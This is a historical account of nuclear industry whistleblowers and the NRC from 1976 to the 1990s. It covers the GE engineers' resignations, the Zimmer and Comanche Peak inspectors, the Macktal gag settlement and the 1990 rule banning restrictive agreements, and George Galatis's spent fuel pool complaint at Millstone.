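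Robert Pollard, who coordinated the NRC's licensing review of the third reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, was the first to resign. He did so on 13 January, and minutes later the CBS reporter Mike Wallace put his charges to the NRC's chairman, William Anders, in a filmed interview. The NRC (1976) said in a press release the following week that Anders had not heard the charges before. Time's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that Pollard called the plant "an accident waiting to happen". Charles Luce, the chairman of Consolidated Edison, which built the plant, replied that it had run for twelve years without harming the public.

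Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, managers in General Electric's nuclear division, resigned on 2 February. They belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group that wanted to change society, and another member helped them time the announcement for maximum effect. Later that month all four engineers appeared before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The record of its hearings, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), is almost 1,800 pages long.

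One of their main targets was the Mark I containment, which surrounds many of General Electric's older reactors. It consists of a steel vessel joined by pipes to a doughnut-shaped tank about half full of water. If a reactor pipe breaks, steam rushes into the tank and condenses in the water, which keeps the pressure down and allows a smaller, cheaper building. Tests for a later design had shown that the first rush of air and steam would throw the water upwards and strain the tank and its supports. The original designers had not allowed for these forces. Bridenbaugh, who had worked on the problem for the company, believed that some plants should shut down until engineers had finished the calculations.

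General Electric stood by the safety of its reactors. The NRC replied that it already knew about the issues. In a letter to a congressman, the NRC (1976) reported that a special task group had re-examined every technical point Pollard made and found that each had received "adequate consideration". It gave a similar answer to the three General Electric engineers. But an agency can consider a fault adequately and still leave it unrepaired. The NRC was also assessing its own work, though it asked an outside committee for a second opinion.

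That body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews reactor licence applications independently of the NRC's staff. In *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, its chairman, Moeller (1976), told Congress that most of the issues were familiar but six were wholly or partly new to the committee. The staff had examined four of the six, judged that they were not a problem, and so had not passed them on. These four were the need to update training simulators, the risk that firefighting water could start a nuclear reaction in stored fresh fuel, and two effects on the concrete pedestal that supports a reactor. A fifth was whether control rooms should have a standard layout to reduce human error.

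The last issue was how well emergency cooling water spreads over a hot reactor core, which recent European and General Electric tests had called into doubt. The committee checked its files and found that it had never received the minutes of a September 1974 discussion between the NRC's staff and General Electric. The staff concluded that the effect raised no significant safety concern, although the company was still studying its earliest reactors. This is good evidence that the resignations gave reviewers information they had lacked, but the information was less alarming than the engineers' public warnings.

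The committee's records on Indian Point partly supported both sides. Members had been dissatisfied with the arrangement of the electrical and control systems at the second reactor, but the owner had then changed the arrangement to their satisfaction.

Several of the problems the engineers raised later led to changes. Owners of Mark I plants strengthened their tanks and supports under an NRC programme that ran into the 1980s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which operators misread the state of the reactor, the NRC required reviews of control room design and later demanded better simulators. The resignations probably contributed little to these changes, because the NRC had asked Mark I owners about the forces in the tank in 1975, before anybody resigned, and the accident would have forced attention to control rooms anyway. The engineers were in the news again in 2011, when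 Mark I reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down. Those reactors had lost power and cooling for long periods, a different problem from the water forces at issue in 1976.

### What led Congress to act in 1978

The documents give only weak support for reading the 1978 law as Congress's answer to Silkwood and the engineers. The employee protection provision was a short part of *Public Law 95-601* (1978), which set the NRC's budget for the year. It began in the Senate, and the House bill had nothing like it. The negotiators explained it in two sentences in *House Conf. Rep. No. 95-1796* (1978), without mentioning any worker or company.

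In 1972, two years before Silkwood died, Congress had already protected workers who testified or sued under the Federal Water Pollution Control Act, as the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Federal Water Pollution Control Act* records. Smart's lawyers named this law and similar environmental ones as the model for the nuclear provision.

The law would also have done little for the engineers, because they had resigned and it was aimed mainly at employers who dismiss or penalise people. It did not cover Pollard's employer, the NRC. The engineers' complaints are more clearly connected to U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-209* (1977), which required the NRC to draw up a plan for dealing with unresolved reactor safety issues. The NRC put the Mark I forces on its list of these issues.

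William Smart's case matches the 1978 law much more closely. Smart was an ironworker for Daniel Construction, the main contractor at the Callaway plant in Missouri. In 1977 he noticed defective steel plates set into concrete walls, badly spaced reinforcing bars and unreliable records of who had made certain welds. He told his supervisors and then the NRC. According to Smart's brief, NRC officials promised him anonymity and protection, and in December they asked him to go to the site with them at night and point out the faults.

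Daniel fired Smart on 21 March 1978, saying he had disobeyed a foreman. Six days later the NRC sent the plant's owner, Union Electric, a notice of violations that confirmed many of his reports. When NRC investigators came to ask about the firing, Daniel turned them away. The NRC moved to suspend the plant's construction permits until the company cooperated, and Union Electric argued that the agency had no right to investigate a labour dispute. An NRC lawyer, James Murray, admitted at a hearing in August that the agency could do little for Smart: "We can't get his job back for him."

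Congress was considering the new law during this dispute, and the law filled the gap Murray had described. Murray (1978), in *Staff Brief Opposing Exceptions to Initial Decision*, quoted Senator Gary Hart, who managed the bill in the Senate. Hart had told colleagues in September that the Department of Labor's new power to help workers would not reduce the NRC's existing authority to investigate retaliation and punish licensees. The Callaway dispute was about that authority, which suggests that the sponsors had the case in mind, though the passage does not name Smart. In February 1979, an NRC appeal board upheld the agency's power to investigate.

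Silkwood's death and the 1976 hearings may still have made Congress more willing to pass such a law, since both drew wide publicity and Silkwood's colleagues had complained of exactly the treatment the law forbids. But no sponsor or committee says so in these records.

Smart got his job back without the new law. His union took the firing to arbitration, and on 1 November 1978, five days before the law took effect, the arbitrator ordered Daniel to reinstate him with back pay, according to *William Smart's Notice of His Reinstatement*. He was back at work less than eight months after losing his job. Carolyn Larry, who used the federal law in the 1980s, waited more than four years for an order after a judge had ruled in her favour. Unlike Smart, many of the engineers and inspectors who later relied on the law had no union contract.

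## Inspectors at reactor construction sites in the 1980s and the settlements that silenced some of them

William Smart was an ironworker, but the typical whistleblowers of the 1980s were quality assurance inspectors. Mackowiak, Atchison and Wells, whose cases divided the appeals courts in 1984 and 1985, all checked other people's work at reactor construction sites. Utilities were building dozens of reactors. Inspectors had unusual power over the schedule, because a crew could not pour a concrete wall until an inspector had accepted the steel bars inside it. If the inspector wrote a nonconformance report instead, that work stopped until an engineer decided whether to repair the fault, replace the part or accept it as it was.

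Delay was expensive because a utility borrows heavily to build a plant and earns little from it until it runs. Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant* reported that the Zimmer plant's three owners had $1.6 billion at stake. At 10 percent interest, a debt of that size costs about $440,000 a day, so an inspector whose report delayed the opening by a week could cost the owners about $3 million.

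Inspectors also leave more evidence than other workers because their job is to record faults. Their prominence in the case files does not prove that welders and electricians noticed fewer faults.

### Zimmer

Cincinnati Gas & Electric and two partner utilities were building Zimmer on the Ohio River, with the Kaiser company as main contractor. Thomas Applegate, who drew outside attention to the site, was a private detective, not an inspector. Cincinnati Gas & Electric had hired him to catch workers cheating on their time cards, but he came away with broader claims of faulty welds, an improper shortcut in flushing out the pipes, mismanagement and crime.

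Applegate took these claims to the NRC in early 1980. By his account, the agency agreed to investigate only after he contacted the office of its chairman, John Ahearne. A regional investigator named Phillip met him in March and examined three points, two about welds and one about the flushing. The investigation ended in July with a notice of violation, and in August the utility wrote to explain its corrections, according to an NRC list of documents.

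The Government Accountability Project, which gives legal help to whistleblowers, thought the investigation was too narrow because it had left out the quality assurance programme and the alleged mismanagement. In December 1980 the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives reports of wrongdoing in government, forwarded the allegations to Ahearne. A week later, according to another NRC list, the NRC's internal auditors told him they would review the first investigation.

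In *Comments on OIA Report on the Adequacy of IE Investigation*, Phillip objected that the auditors had misunderstood the job by assuming that an investigator should establish whether each allegation was literally true. He had not set out to vindicate or discredit Applegate. That is a reasonable view of a safety regulator's work, but it is also a reason to look beyond the welds an informant names, and the largest failure at Zimmer was in the quality assurance programme.

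The NRC's regional office opened a second, much wider investigation in early 1981 and interviewed workers at the site. On 8 April it required the utility to strengthen its quality assurance, and it later made the company recheck completed work. An NRC appraisal of the plant's performance up to March 1982 described "a major breakdown" in the programme. According to Time, the utility had skimped on quality control to contain costs.

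The NRC fined the utility $200,000 in November 1981, after finding the first of some 15,000 violations of NRC quality assurance rules. The fine was less than half a day's interest on $1.6 billion. A year later the NRC halted construction because the utility was still not meeting the agency's requirements.

The 15,000 violations were breaches of quality assurance rules, and many may have involved sound steel with poor records. Regional officials told the commissioners in October 1981 that most of the problems seemed "largely programmatic". According to an NRC reply to critics, they based this judgement on limited measurements of their own. They still ordered the recheck. Without reliable records, nobody could tell which welds were sound, so the owner would have to pay to re-examine good welds as well as bad ones.

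The NRC had been inspecting Zimmer throughout, but its regional office conceded in a memorandum that its past inspections and investigations had "failed to identify significant problems" there. The office denied any intent to conceal this. Critics alleged that regional officials had ignored or deleted evidence in their files that hardware was faulty and that the utility knew of the breakdown. The region said it knew of no basis for that charge. The NRC's chairman later ordered an inquiry into whether the internal auditors had reviewed the first investigation in good faith. The NRC lawyers who conducted the inquiry began with documents from a lawsuit that the Government Accountability Project had filed in Applegate's name to obtain the auditors' records.

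Even during the second investigation, the NRC was slow to accept the Government Accountability Project's conclusions. In May 1981 the group asked it to suspend Zimmer's construction permit, and NRC staff answered that the group's letter contained no new information. Construction was halted about eighteen months later.

To finish the reactor, the owners would now have had to check and repair years of work at an uncertain cost. In January 1984 they decided to convert the plant to coal, and it began generating power in 1991. Section 210 played no visible part in any of this. An outside group with lawyers got the NRC to look again, and when the NRC's own investigators widened their inquiry, they confirmed that the programme had failed.

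At Diablo Canyon in California, a serious error came to light without a whistleblower's campaign. In 1981 the owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, found that engineers had used the wrong drawings when calculating how parts of the plant would respond to an earthquake. The company told the NRC, which suspended its licence pending a new design review. Pacific Gas & Electric could correct this kind of error from its files because, unlike a buried weld, a calculation stays on paper for another engineer to repeat. The NRC sent the suspension order and a summary of the Zimmer investigation to another utility to help it judge its own quality assurance.

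### Comanche Peak

Brown & Root built Texas Utilities' two-reactor Comanche Peak plant, southwest of Fort Worth. It dismissed the inspector Charles Atchison in 1982, and the Secretary of Labor ruled in his favour in June 1983. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* then relied on that ruling to propose a $40,000 fine against the utility. The NRC treated the firing as a quality assurance problem and said it wanted to emphasize that the quality assurance programme must work. But the Fifth Circuit ruled against Atchison in 1984, so Section 210 did not help him in the end.

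The Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE), led by Juanita Ellis of Dallas, gave workers another way to be heard. A plant could not run without an operating licence, and people with a stake in the decision could request a hearing before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of NRC judges. They could then demand documents, question the utility's witnesses and call their own. CASE and two other groups requested a hearing on Comanche Peak, but the others had withdrawn by early 1982. In a later filing with the NRC, CASE said that there would have been no public hearings without these requests. It also acknowledged that whistleblowers had been important to the plant's safety.

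The hearings went on for years and focused increasingly on the plant's design. The utility started a programme of reinspection and correction, and the NRC ordered it to redesign and rebuild major parts of the plant, according to Fort Worth Weekly. By 1988 the plant had cost $9.1 billion, Jeff Posey reported in *D Magazine*. That total includes the original construction as well as the repairs.

William Counsil, who had taken over the utility's nuclear operations in 1985, wrote to Ellis that CASE had revealed design faults in "substantial portions of the plant" that neither the utility, the NRC nor outside experts had fully recognised (The Texas Observer, 1989). The letter was part of a settlement offer, so Counsil had a reason to flatter Ellis. But he also had a strong reason not to exaggerate the faults, because the utility would soon ask state regulators for higher rates to pay for the plant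 and would have to persuade them that its managers had built it wisely. Texas Monthly's *Power Switch* asked why wise managers would have needed a $10 million settlement with CASE.

The two sides signed that settlement on 28 June 1988, and the licensing board closed the case on 13 July. CASE received $4.5 million, which covered almost a decade of expenses, and a five-year seat on a committee that monitored the plant. The utility also agreed to try in good faith to settle workers' retaliation claims for a total of up to $5.5 million. The number of workers who shared this money is unclear. The Texas Observer put it at about 50, some of whom had lost their jobs after reporting construction problems, while Senate staff spoke of 11. If the utility paid the full amount, the average was about $110,000 for 50 workers or $500,000 for 11.

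Opponents of the plant were angry. Aronson (1989) argued in *The Co-opting of CASE* that the group most responsible for exposing the plant's problems had put it on a fast track to a licence. Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation, which had left the hearings in 1982, tried to take CASE's place, but the NRC refused in December 1988. CASE kept its right to monitor the plant and appeared at NRC briefings, but it had given up the public hearing in which workers could testify under oath. When the first reactor was about to get its full-power licence in 1990, Ellis told the NRC that she could not say the plant was safe.

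### What the companies said in reply

Utilities argued that many allegations were wrong or trivial and caused expensive delays. Some complaints fit that description. In February 1981 a worker at Zimmer told investigators that he had asked for a pipefitter to stay with a concrete crew to keep concrete from clogging the floor drains, and that Kaiser's supervisors had disagreed. A draft NRC report noted that the drains were not safety equipment and would carry no radioactive liquid until after the plant started up.

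Comanche Peak had an in-house programme, SAFETEAM, to investigate workers' concerns. In a 1992 letter to Senator Phil Gramm, the NRC said an inspection before the first reactor was licensed had found that SAFETEAM protected workers' confidentiality and investigated thoroughly. This supports the utility's claim that workers could raise concerns within the company, though it is weaker evidence about the years when many of them first complained.

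The argument about delay is harder to dismiss, because customers may have to pay for the delay and a false alarm can hold up work as long as a real one. But at both plants much of the expense came from checking finished work whose quality the owner could not demonstrate, and listening to inspectors earlier would have left less to recheck.

### Joseph Macktal's settlement

Joseph Macktal, an electrician, joined Brown & Root at Comanche Peak in January 1985. The Fifth Circuit's *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991) records that he went to SAFETEAM six times between October 1985 and January 1986. On 2 January 1986, the company wrote him up for 15 absences or early departures in the past year, including five in December. He replied the next day that managers were harassing him for raising safety problems, and asked to be relieved of his duties until outside agencies had resolved the matter.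 Brown & Root treated this as a resignation and escorted him off the site.

Macktal filed a complaint under Section 210. The Department of Labor's first investigation found no merit in it, and he asked for a hearing. On 18 November 1986, the day the hearing was due to start, the judge encouraged the two sides to settle, and their lawyers reached a deal. Brown & Root paid $35,000, of which Macktal received $15,000 and his lawyers $20,000. Macktal later alleged that his lawyers had threatened to drop him and charge him $12,000 if he refused. He withdrew a request for the department to review their conduct but still argued that the pressure made the settlement invalid.

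Brown & Root promised not to tell future employers that it had been dissatisfied with him, and the parties agreed to keep the settlement confidential. Its third paragraph went further:

- Macktal would not testify voluntarily in any court or agency proceeding about the safe operation of Comanche Peak.
- If he received a subpoena, he would tell Brown & Root and take reasonable steps to avoid testifying.
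- His lawyers would not call him as a witness or encourage anyone else to do so.

Macktal said the agreement stopped him from telling the NRC about some of his concerns. According to an NRC paper, the written terms probably did not go that far, because they dealt with testimony and did not clearly prohibit a private report. But CASE was still opposing the plant's licence when he signed, and a private report would not have let CASE question him in front of the judges deciding the case.

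The company said it wanted to keep Macktal from reopening his Labor Department complaint in another forum, and that he had had ample opportunity to give the NRC safety information before he signed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workers paid not to testify* (1989). A spokesman for the utility also questioned his motives, noting that he had raised the issue more than a year after leaving his job. The spokesman called the restrictions "really very narrow", according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts* (1989).

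Macktal told reporters about the agreement after CASE's own settlement became public in 1988. By then the licensing hearings had ended. He asked to intervene in the licensing case himself, but the utility and the NRC's staff opposed him, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1989).

### The Senate hearing and the NRC's change of mind

The NRC did not object to the agreement at first. In December 1988 the commissioners wrote that they saw no violation of federal law or NRC rules in it. The Washington Post reported that in late April 1989, shortly before a Senate hearing on the subject, the agency told plant operators that such agreements were "not acceptable".

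The Senate's Subcommittee on Nuclear Regulation, chaired by Senator John Breaux, held the hearing on 4 May. The U.S. Senate's *Comanche Peak and Rancho Seco nuclear powerplants* (1989) gives its subject as secret agreements restricting testimony, along with the finances of a California plant. Breaux's staff had found at least one case besides Macktal's.

The NRC also investigated Macktal's account of how the settlement was reached. He alleged that he met Brown & Root's president, Lewis Austin, at a motel in late 1986, and that Austin then telephoned and offered to settle if Macktal would forget about Comanche Peak and move to Arizona. Taylor (1990), in *Completed OI Investigation Regarding Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root*, reported that Macktal had asked for the meeting and that investigators found nothing illegal in it. They regarded Austin's proposal as an ordinary offer to settle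 a lawsuit.

The NRC took more than three months to get Macktal's evidence. His new lawyers insisted on an interview in Washington, a promise of confidentiality and 30 days' notice, and he did not comply with a subpoena until a federal court ordered him to testify. When technical staff questioned him in September 1989, he raised no safety issues that were new to them.

This weakens the claim that the agreement hid a hazard. But the NRC could judge this only because Macktal had broken his silence, and the licensing board had closed its case more than a year earlier. Even a witness who repeats known allegations can help a board decide how seriously to take them.

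### How many agreements there were

On 27 April 1989 the NRC ordered nuclear utilities, their main contractors and other large licensees to search their past and current agreements for restrictive clauses and tell any worker who had signed one to ignore it. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Workers' Silence Probed* (1989) reported that the order also covered clauses that kept a worker's lawyer from giving the NRC safety information. Companies had until 31 July to report what they found, according to the NRC's letter to Brown & Root.

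By August they had identified 18 agreements with clauses that might be restrictive. Some had settled state or federal lawsuits unrelated to Section 210. The NRC reviewed the agreements and sent certified letters to workers whose agreements looked restrictive, asking them to report any safety concerns they had withheld. It did not write to Macktal or two others because it was already in touch with them.

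Eighteen is better read as a minimum, because the companies searched their own files and some interpreted the order narrowly. Hannon (1989), in *Responses to Mr. Stello's Letter of April 27, 1989*, found that the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin had looked only at agreements connected with Section 210 and had left out its contractors. The search also could not count offers that workers had refused.

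The Nuclear Management and Resources Council, which represented the industry, had complained that the NRC was writing a rule based on a single case. It withdrew that objection in a December 1989 letter to the NRC, after learning of the 18 agreements and meeting Breaux's staff.

### The 1990 rule

The NRC's *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989) proposed to ban restrictive agreements. Of the 43 comments, 36 opposed the proposal and seven supported it with changes. The final version took effect on 20 April 1990. Under the reactor provision, 10 CFR 50.7(f), no agreement affecting employment may "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from protected activity.

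The rule covers all agreements about pay or working conditions, including severance deals and settlements of ordinary lawsuits. The NRC chose this scope because several of the clauses companies had reported came from such lawsuits. It rejected the argument that existing law was enough, because companies had signed the agreements while that law was in force.

The NRC also asked whether a worker could be allowed to give up the right to testify while keeping other ways of reaching the agency. The Secretary of Labor had decided a case about such a clause in July 1989, on the day the NRC published its proposal. A worker named Polizzi had agreed not to appear voluntarily as a witness in NRC proceedings, but his agreement explicitly let him take all his safety concerns to the agency. The Secretary still found the restriction unenforceable. The NRC decided that it could not reliably separate good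 restrictions from bad ones and banned them all.

The NRC proposed making licensees review their contractors' settlements in advance, and many companies objected to the burden. The NRC dropped that requirement because the Polizzi decision showed that the Department of Labor would be checking settlements under Section 210. Licensees remain responsible if a contractor breaks the rule, even if they did not know about the agreement.

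Commissioner Thomas Roberts voted against the rule. Commissioner James Curtiss supported it reluctantly. He wrote that if any limit on what a person may tell the NRC is unacceptable, it should not matter whether that person is an employee. The rule, however, applies only to employment agreements, so it does not cover a settlement between a utility and a citizens' group.

### The end of Macktal's agreement

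Macktal's own settlement was still in dispute. In November 1989 the Secretary of Labor had struck out its third paragraph and approved the rest, which ended his case and left him with his $15,000. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 1991 that the Secretary could accept a settlement as written, reject it or seek the parties' consent to a change, but could not rewrite it and impose the new version. The court also held that Macktal could not withdraw his consent while he waited for the Secretary to decide.

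Brown & Root then argued that the whole agreement should stand, because the NRC had made the third paragraph unenforceable and Macktal had kept the money. U.S. Secretary of Labor Robert Reich rejected this argument in *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993). He was not sure that the NRC's order protected reports to other agencies, such as the Department of Labor. He also worried that other workers who saw such a clause in an approved settlement would think it was binding.

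The decision gave employers a strong reason to leave these clauses out, because a single such clause could now void the entire settlement. It also sent Macktal back to a hearing seven years after he had settled, and he eventually lost under the pre-1992 law.

### The Connecticut Light & Power decision

Unlike Macktal, John Delcore, an electrical foreman at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, never signed an agreement. His case decided whether a company breaks the law merely by proposing such terms. FindLaw publishes the opinion as *Connecticut Light & Power Company v. Secretary of Labor*.

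A contractor dismissed Delcore in September 1987, and he took several allegations to the NRC's resident inspector. A year later he sued the contractor and Connecticut Light & Power, which ran the plant. In February 1989 the power company's lawyers sent him a draft settlement. It would have barred him from testifying voluntarily against either company, required him to resist subpoenas, and limited what he could tell the NRC and how. His lawyer asked for changes in March. The power company ended the talks on 25 April, and Delcore complained to the Department of Labor on 11 May.

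An administrative law judge ruled against Delcore in 1990, but the Secretary of Labor found in his favour five years later. The Second Circuit upheld the Secretary's decision in 1996. The company argued that Delcore no longer worked at the plant, had been free to refuse the offer and had missed the 30-day deadline.

The court ruled that the law covers former employees when the dispute arises from their job. It accepted the Secretary's view that the offer was an adverse action because its purpose, like that of a dismissal, was "keeping an employee quiet". It also treated the negotiations as one continuing violation that lasted until 25 April, so the complaint met the deadline.

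The company called the clauses commonplace, which suggests that there were more such agreements than the 18 found in 1989. Its corporate group, Northeast Utilities, quickly changed course, and by September 1989 it had described to Senator Breaux a form of agreement that he later praised on the Senate floor.

Delcore won little for himself. The Secretary ordered the companies to stop discriminating, post the decision at work and pay his costs and expenses. The ruling mainly helped later workers, who could object to a restrictive offer without having to sign it first.

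### What a settlement may still keep secret

A nuclear employer and a worker may still agree to keep the details of their settlement private. In 1989 the Secretary of Labor objected only to the third paragraph of Macktal's agreement, not to its confidentiality term.

| Term of the settlement | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| Keeping the sum and other terms from the public | Generally yes, though a copy filed with the Department of Labor may become public |
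| Giving up the worker's own claim to the job or lost pay | Yes |
| Not reporting safety concerns to the NRC, or reporting only some of them | No |
| Not testifying in safety proceedings, or resisting a subpoena | No |
| Withholding trade secrets from the NRC | No, but the employer may ask the worker to tell the NRC that information may be confidential |
| Not discussing the plant with journalists | The rule does not mention this, but it bars the term where the conversation is protected activity |

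The current wording of a parallel NRC rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, also protects reports to the employer.

A settlement of a Section 211 complaint is not fully confidential because it becomes a government record once the parties submit it to the Department of Labor for approval. The department's review board has explained that anyone may request the settlement under the Freedom of Information Act, and that the department must release it unless an exemption applies. The board also checks settlements for restrictions on testimony. In *Boudrie v. Commonwealth Edison Co* (1997), it noted that the worker remained free to take part in any state or federal proceeding.

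How the rule applies to communications with journalists is least certain. The NRC considered banning employers from restricting workers' communications with anyone, but decided this was unnecessary. However, OSHA regards some reports to the news media as protected, so an employer who demands complete silence towards the press risks breaking the rule.

An agreement that settles a state lawsuit, or that comes with a severance payment, may never reach the Department of Labor. The NRC also rejected a proposal to file every settlement in the relevant plant's public records. The agency can penalise an employer for an unlawful clause, but it usually has to learn of the clause from someone who has seen it, most likely the worker who signed the agreement.

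## The Millstone case, 1992 to 1999

When John Delcore finally won his case over the settlement offer in 1996, all three reactors at Millstone were shut down. A complaint by another employee, George Galatis, had helped cause the shutdowns. Galatis was an engineer for the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities. He first reported his concern in 1992, when the federal law was 14 years old and the company already had an employee concerns program. He tried almost every channel open to a nuclear worker.

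### The spent fuel pool

A reactor shuts down every year or two so that workers can replace roughly a third of its fuel. They can move only the used third into the storage pool, or they can move all the fuel there and later put back what is still usable, which is called a full-core offload. A full-core offload leaves the reactor empty during maintenance, but it puts far more heat into the pool because used fuel continues to produce heat through radioactive decay. That heat falls quickly in the first days after shutdown, so the pool must absorb more of it if workers move the fuel sooner.

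The safety analysis for Millstone Unit 1 covered two cases. In the normal case, workers would move a third of the fuel after at least 150 hours, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the "abnormal" case, they would move the full core after 250 hours and would also need the reactor's shutdown cooling system to remove the heat.

The plant did not keep to these times. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), workers began full-core offloads before 250 hours in ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, and before 150 hours in seven of those. TIME's *Nuclear Warriors* reported that Galatis later found plant logs recording a start at 65 hours. By a common rule of thumb, a core gives off roughly 50% more heat at 65 hours than at 250. Galatis believed the plant was putting 23 million BTU of heat into a pool that engineers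 had analysed for 8 million.

Holtec, a consultant to the company, warned that if the main cooling failed, the water could reach 216°F, above its boiling point and the pool's design limit of 150°F. Some of the cooling pipes also lacked the required protection against earthquakes. Galatis feared that after an earthquake the water might boil away and the fuel melt, releasing dangerous amounts of radiation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant*.

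Eric DeBarba, a Northeast vice president, thought these calculations were too cautious. He told TIME that the pool had never boiled and that the staff would have plenty of time to correct any problem. He also cited a 1977 NRC statement that allowed full-core offloads when they were useful for operations.

The NRC later accepted much of this argument. It found in 1999 that the pool had never exceeded its temperature limit and that the two cooling systems together had always had enough capacity. It also encouraged full-core offloads, because they reduce other risks during a shutdown. But in most of the outages, the fuel had produced more heat than the pool's own heat exchangers could remove, so the plant had relied on the second system as well. Nobody had analysed that arrangement for fuel that hot, and from 1980 to 1991 operators had connected the second system without a written procedure.

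### Paul Blanch and the workers before Galatis

Galatis had watched what happened to Paul Blanch, an engineer who reported faulty safety instruments at Millstone in 1989. The NRC's Millstone Independent Review Group examined how the company and the agency had handled such complaints, and its report describes an unnamed engineer whose history matches Blanch's. Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), a state body set up to monitor the plants, reprinted the report.

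The engineer had warned that transmitters made by Rosemount could leak oil and then fail when a plant needed them. After he said so at a meeting with the NRC in March 1989, his supervisor criticised his conduct and told him he would no longer do the Rosemount work. That August, a consultant hired by Northeast concluded that managers had harassed him. Senior managers disagreed, though the company reprimanded two of the engineer's superiors. In September the company began auditing his group's time records, and he complained to the Department of Labor.

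The Labor Department's first investigation found that the company had retaliated against Blanch. He then settled, reluctantly by his own account, and left the company in February 1993. Northeast Utilities' report on his allegations (1992) also records a complaint, a preliminary finding and a settlement. The NRC fined the company $100,000 in May 1993, four years after Blanch first complained. Northeast denied any violation but paid the fine.

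His technical warning had more success. The NRC sent plants a bulletin about the transmitters in March 1990, and in 1994 it cited Rosemount for failing to evaluate the fault properly or tell its customers about it.

About two dozen Millstone employees claimed in these years that the company had fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns, according to TIME. Some of these claims failed. The review group studied nine cases closely. In six of them, officials at the NRC or the Department of Labor found retaliation at some stage, although other officials sometimes disagreed. The group had picked the nine from several hundred files, and eight had already attracted press attention, so these cases don't give a rate for the whole plant.

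Many of the concerns were minor. Two of the nine workers had sent the NRC more than 750 concerns, which led to about 22 violations, all at the low end of the agency's scale. Northeast dismissed both men in 1991. Allegations about Millstone fell from about 140 that year to about 30 in 1993, and the review group attributed the drop largely to the two men's departure.

### Galatis inside the company, 1992 to 1995

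Galatis found the problem by accident in March 1992 while ordering a replacement part for a heat exchanger. He needed to know how much heat it had to handle, but the safety report had no calculation for what the plant was actually doing. According to TIME, colleagues in the licensing department told him the calculation existed but could not produce it.

In June Galatis set out the problem in a memo. Nothing happened for three months, until he filed an internal violation notice and George Betancourt, a colleague who specialised in used fuel, wrote in support. In January 1993 Galatis asked Richard Kacich, the director of nuclear licensing, to bring in Holtec, which agreed that the pool raised an unanalysed safety question. In May he threatened to go to the NRC, and DeBarba formed a task force.

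The NRC's *Case No. 1-96-002* (1999) is a study of two demotions from this period, with the names removed. A supervisor had backed a concern about the used fuel. Members of the task force met four to six times before one of them gave up, complaining of the company's "continuing desire to circumvent the issue". One employee then took the concern to Northeast's Nuclear Safety Concerns Program and to the NRC.

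On 8 October 1993 Stephen Scace, the vice president in charge of Millstone, attended a public hearing in New London with Kacich and praised that program. According to the transcript, NRC (1993), he said that interviews with about 85 randomly chosen employees had confirmed a high rate of satisfaction with it. He advised the agency not to make such programs compulsory and warned against major changes based on "anecdotal evidence". That month Galatis was writing to the head of Northeast's nuclear group and to its president, because the company still had not settled his concern.

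Northeast hired a second consulting firm, which also agreed with Galatis. The company then brought in Jim Partlow, a retired NRC official, who questioned Galatis for four hours about his motives. After reading the technical reports, Partlow changed his mind. In March 1994 he criticised the company for its slowness and suggested that it reward Galatis. Northeast created another task force and moved the fuel in stages that spring, but it did not modify the cooling system.

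Acting on Galatis's claim would be expensive, so the company had good reasons to check it first. Galatis said bringing the pool up to standard would cost $5 million to $15 million, while each full-core offload could save about $18 million and avoid 30 days of lost operation. But by March 1994, two consulting firms and a former regulator had supported him.

### The petition of August 1995

Under an NRC rule known as 2.206, anyone may petition the agency to act against a licensee. Galatis filed a petition on 21 August 1995 with We the People, a Massachusetts group that helped nuclear whistleblowers. His lawyer was Ernest Hadley. They asked the NRC to:

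- suspend Unit 1's licence until 60 days after the plant complied with it;
- revoke the licence until the plant complied fully;
- analyse what would happen if the pool lost all its water; and
- penalise the company for knowingly breaking its licence and making false statements.

They also asked the NRC to refuse a licence change that Northeast had requested in July, which would make full-core offloads a normal practice. The agency replied in October that their objection did not belong in such a petition, but it kept their other requests under review.

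The petition made Galatis unpopular inside the plant. A senior vice president, Don Miller, warned employees that "experienced antinuclear activists" wanted to close the station and eliminate 2,500 jobs. One colleague told Galatis that he was taking food from the colleague's daughter. Betancourt had testified to an NRC inspector in support of Galatis in July. By Betancourt's account, a personnel officer told him less than a week later that he wasn't a team player and went through the rules on dismissal. The officer called this account "slanted".

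DeBarba formed a team to prepare the pool for the autumn offload and left both men off it. The team identified six serious problems, most of which Galatis had already raised, and the company hurried to fix them. The NRC granted the licence change on 9 November, and workers began moving fuel the next morning. Galatis had failed to stop the practice, but the pool was now better prepared to handle it.

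### What the NRC had known

The NRC had known about the full-core offloads for years. Northeast had described the practice to NRC staff at a June 1988 meeting, and Galatis found safety reports suggesting that inspectors had known since at least 1987. The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency's conduct, found that regional staff knew of the offloads but said they had not realised that the practice conflicted with the plant's safety analysis. Headquarters staff had missed opportunities to check. In a November 1995 letter, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, told Senator Joseph Lieberman that the Inspector General had found no evidence of a conspiracy with the company.

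Leo Norton, the acting Inspector General, told TIME, "The agency completely failed." Jim Andersen, the NRC's project manager for Unit 1, had learned in June 1993 that the offloads were a problem but did not tell his superiors. Northeast formally reported the issue that October but left out the dates of at least seven early offloads. In April 1994 the NRC recorded it as a minor violation that needed no formal citation. In 1999 the agency said it would have acted more severely if it had known the full extent of the problem.

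Some officials also handled Galatis's complaint carelessly. An NRC investigator discussed his charges with Northeast, and the agency called this an inadvertent breach of confidentiality. Galatis found a draft NRC inspection report on the pool in the company's files.

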